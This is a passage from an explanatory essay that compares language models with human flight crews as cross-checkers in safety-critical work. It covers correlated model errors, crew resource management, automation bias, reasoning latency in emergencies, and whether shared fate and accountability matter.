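Mixing families made little practical difference, though. Both models in a pair accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. A second way of reading the judgements gave 8.4% and 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more, since the rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. Someone choosing a checker should therefore consider its accuracy before its family.

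Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An operator could ask two models separately whether a valve is open and whether it is closed. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if the valve is open and both models consistently answer that it is closed, the method doesn't detect the error. The operators at Three Mile Island had this kind of consistent but wrong account of their stuck valve.

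Other studies measured shared mistakes differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The true difference may be smaller, because the human figure comes from other research and a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

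### Crews that challenge each other

Human checkers share errors too, because two pilots look at the same instruments and have often had the same training. Pilots may also notice a mistake and say nothing. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 that the crew had contributed to. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error. The errors that most often went unchallenged were captains' failures to make a necessary decision, such as breaking off an approach. More than half the first officers were in their first year in that position, and in 11 of the 15 accidents where the pilots' history together was known, they had never flown together before that day.

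These figures show where cross-checking tends to fail, and airlines can train for that. They do not measure how often it works, because an error that a colleague catches seldom ends in an accident. Crew resource management teaches crews to use everything and everyone available, including colleagues' opinions. The industry developed it after accidents in which crews were at fault, and medicine later adopted it, according to Shively, Lachter and colleagues. It does not always work, and the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found about 15 accidents at major American airlines between 1983 and 1995 in which pilots had not applied the training's principles correctly.

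Adding a second person without such training may achieve little. In *Automation*, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs on a simulated flying task. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave false instructions about six others. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, but pairs did not do significantly better than individuals.

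Telling students to verify the aid's instructions did not significantly help either. Students who were taught how people come to rely too much on automation followed fewer false instructions (2.59 instead of 3.84), but missed as many unannounced events. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, which may have reduced the benefit of having two people, though real co-pilots have other work too.

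Regulators still value the second pilot. EASA, the European aviation regulator, commissioned research on letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps, and on flying with a single pilot throughout. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) quotes the conclusion that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the loss of cross-checking, fatigue and incapacitation among the risks. Waking the second pilot is only a partial remedy. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a simulator experiment in which crews had difficulty working together again after a problem interrupted one pilot's rest.

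Nobody seems to have measured how correlated two pilots' errors are in an emergency, so it is unclear whether a trained crew's errors are more independent than those of two language models. Two pilots have the advantage of different life experiences, but a model checking another has no captain to defer to. Engineers can also avoid many of the models' shared errors by checking the output with a fixed rule or a physical simulation, neither of which learned from the same text.

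### The time available

A machine has no startle reflex to recover from, but one that reasons in words may still respond more slowly than a person. In the *Realtime-Bench* games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the AI agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. These are intervals between actions, not reaction times to a sudden event, but they give a rough idea of the possible delay. A car at 40 miles per hour needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road. At that speed it travels 16 metres in 0.87 seconds, 52 metres in 2.9 seconds and 198 metres in 11.1 seconds.

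Tang and colleagues tested how much the delay mattered by stopping the clock while the models reasoned. With the clock stopped and the models set to reason at length, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks, compared with 14% when the clock ran normally. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%.

Part of that delay comes from the computers and networks that run a model, so the researchers also tried a clock that advanced by one second for every 64 tokens the model produced. A model that wrote 640 tokens of reasoning would then act ten seconds late, whatever hardware it ran on. Under this clock, Claude completed 30% of the tasks and Gemini 34%. Speed alone was not enough, since a model called Jev 1.13 answered in under a second but succeeded three times in a row on only 8% of the tasks.

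Whether a model's slowness matters depends on the emergency. Crews who hear an engine surge during take-off often decide and act within two seconds, so a model that needs 11 seconds is too slow to help them. The crew of Flight 1549 had about 210 seconds, enough for a model to make 18 such decisions, and the crew of United 232 had 44 minutes. People can also act quickly without understanding what is happening. The 737 crew near Brisbane took 80 seconds to realise that their autopilot was off, and even a slow model could have checked the autopilot several times in that period.

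Engineers can combine fast and slow systems. An ordinary autopilot corrects an aeroplane's bank many times a second without written reasoning. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes an agent with a fast part that reacts and a slow part that plans. As tasks became harder and time shorter, this agent did better than agents with only one part. Training can also teach a model when to stop thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, agents trained for time pressure earned on average 33% more reward than the best alternative on familiar tasks and 55% more on unfamiliar ones. The tasks came from two simple games, *Frogger* and *Snake*, so it is not yet known whether the method works for a control room or an aircraft.

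### Shared fate and accountability

A pilot on board will probably die if the aeroplane crashes. Joslin, in *Remote pilots and ‘shared fates’*, argues that this affects how much risk a pilot will accept, and that regulators should consider it before they let remote pilots fly passengers. Joslin quotes transcripts from crashes of uncrewed American military aircraft in which the remote pilots sound detached, including one who says, "Yeah, we crashed." Joslin also cites studies in which remote pilots flew less aggressively when their control station moved with the aircraft.

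The transcripts are weak evidence because nobody was on board, so taking more risk may have been reasonable. The studies of motion are better evidence, but pilots also use motion to sense what the aircraft is doing, so they may have flown more gently because they were better informed, not because they felt in danger. Shared fate also doesn't deter a pilot who wants to die, as in the Germanwings crash of 2015, which Joslin treats as an exception.

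Accountability is a separate motive, since a surgeon does not share the patient's fate but may have to answer for the operation. In a thesis for Arizona State University, Wilkins reports earlier findings that accountability can reduce some biases and improve performance, but notes that little research covers people working with automation. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested accountability with pilots of highly automated airliners. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, perhaps because professional pilots already know they have to answer for a flight. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way.

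Training can give a model something that works like a motive, because a developer can penalise carelessness millions of times before the model controls anything. But a model in use does not risk its life or its licence. The consequences fall on the company, as when California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Such penalties give managers a reason to fix the software, but they cannot make a car more careful in the moments before a crash.

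Shared fate has therefore not been proven to improve performance, and fear can also make people perform worse. Its effect on trust is clearer. Joslin cites numerous surveys in which passengers were reluctant to fly without a pilot on board. Such reluctance can be reasonable even if shared fate does not improve flying, because passengers who cannot judge an aircraft's condition can see that someone who knows more about it is willing to board.

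### Will the differences last?

ARC Prize's results provide some of the best evidence that the differences are shrinking. Before launching its puzzle games, the foundation expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. On this view, many supposed limits of machines were only limits of particular models. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* supports a similar view of response time, treating it as something agents can learn to manage, and faster computers would also help.

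*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that at least one difference will not disappear as models improve. It found that more accurate models make more similar errors, especially if they have the same developer or underlying design. If that continues, better models will be worse at catching one another's remaining mistakes. Joslin's concern about shared fate would also remain, because a more capable model still has no life at stake.

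Both views can be right about checking. Suppose better training reduces each model's miss rate from 10% to 1%, while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance that both miss an error falls from 5.5% to 0.8%, so the pair is safer. But the second model now catches only 20% of the first one's misses, down from 45%.
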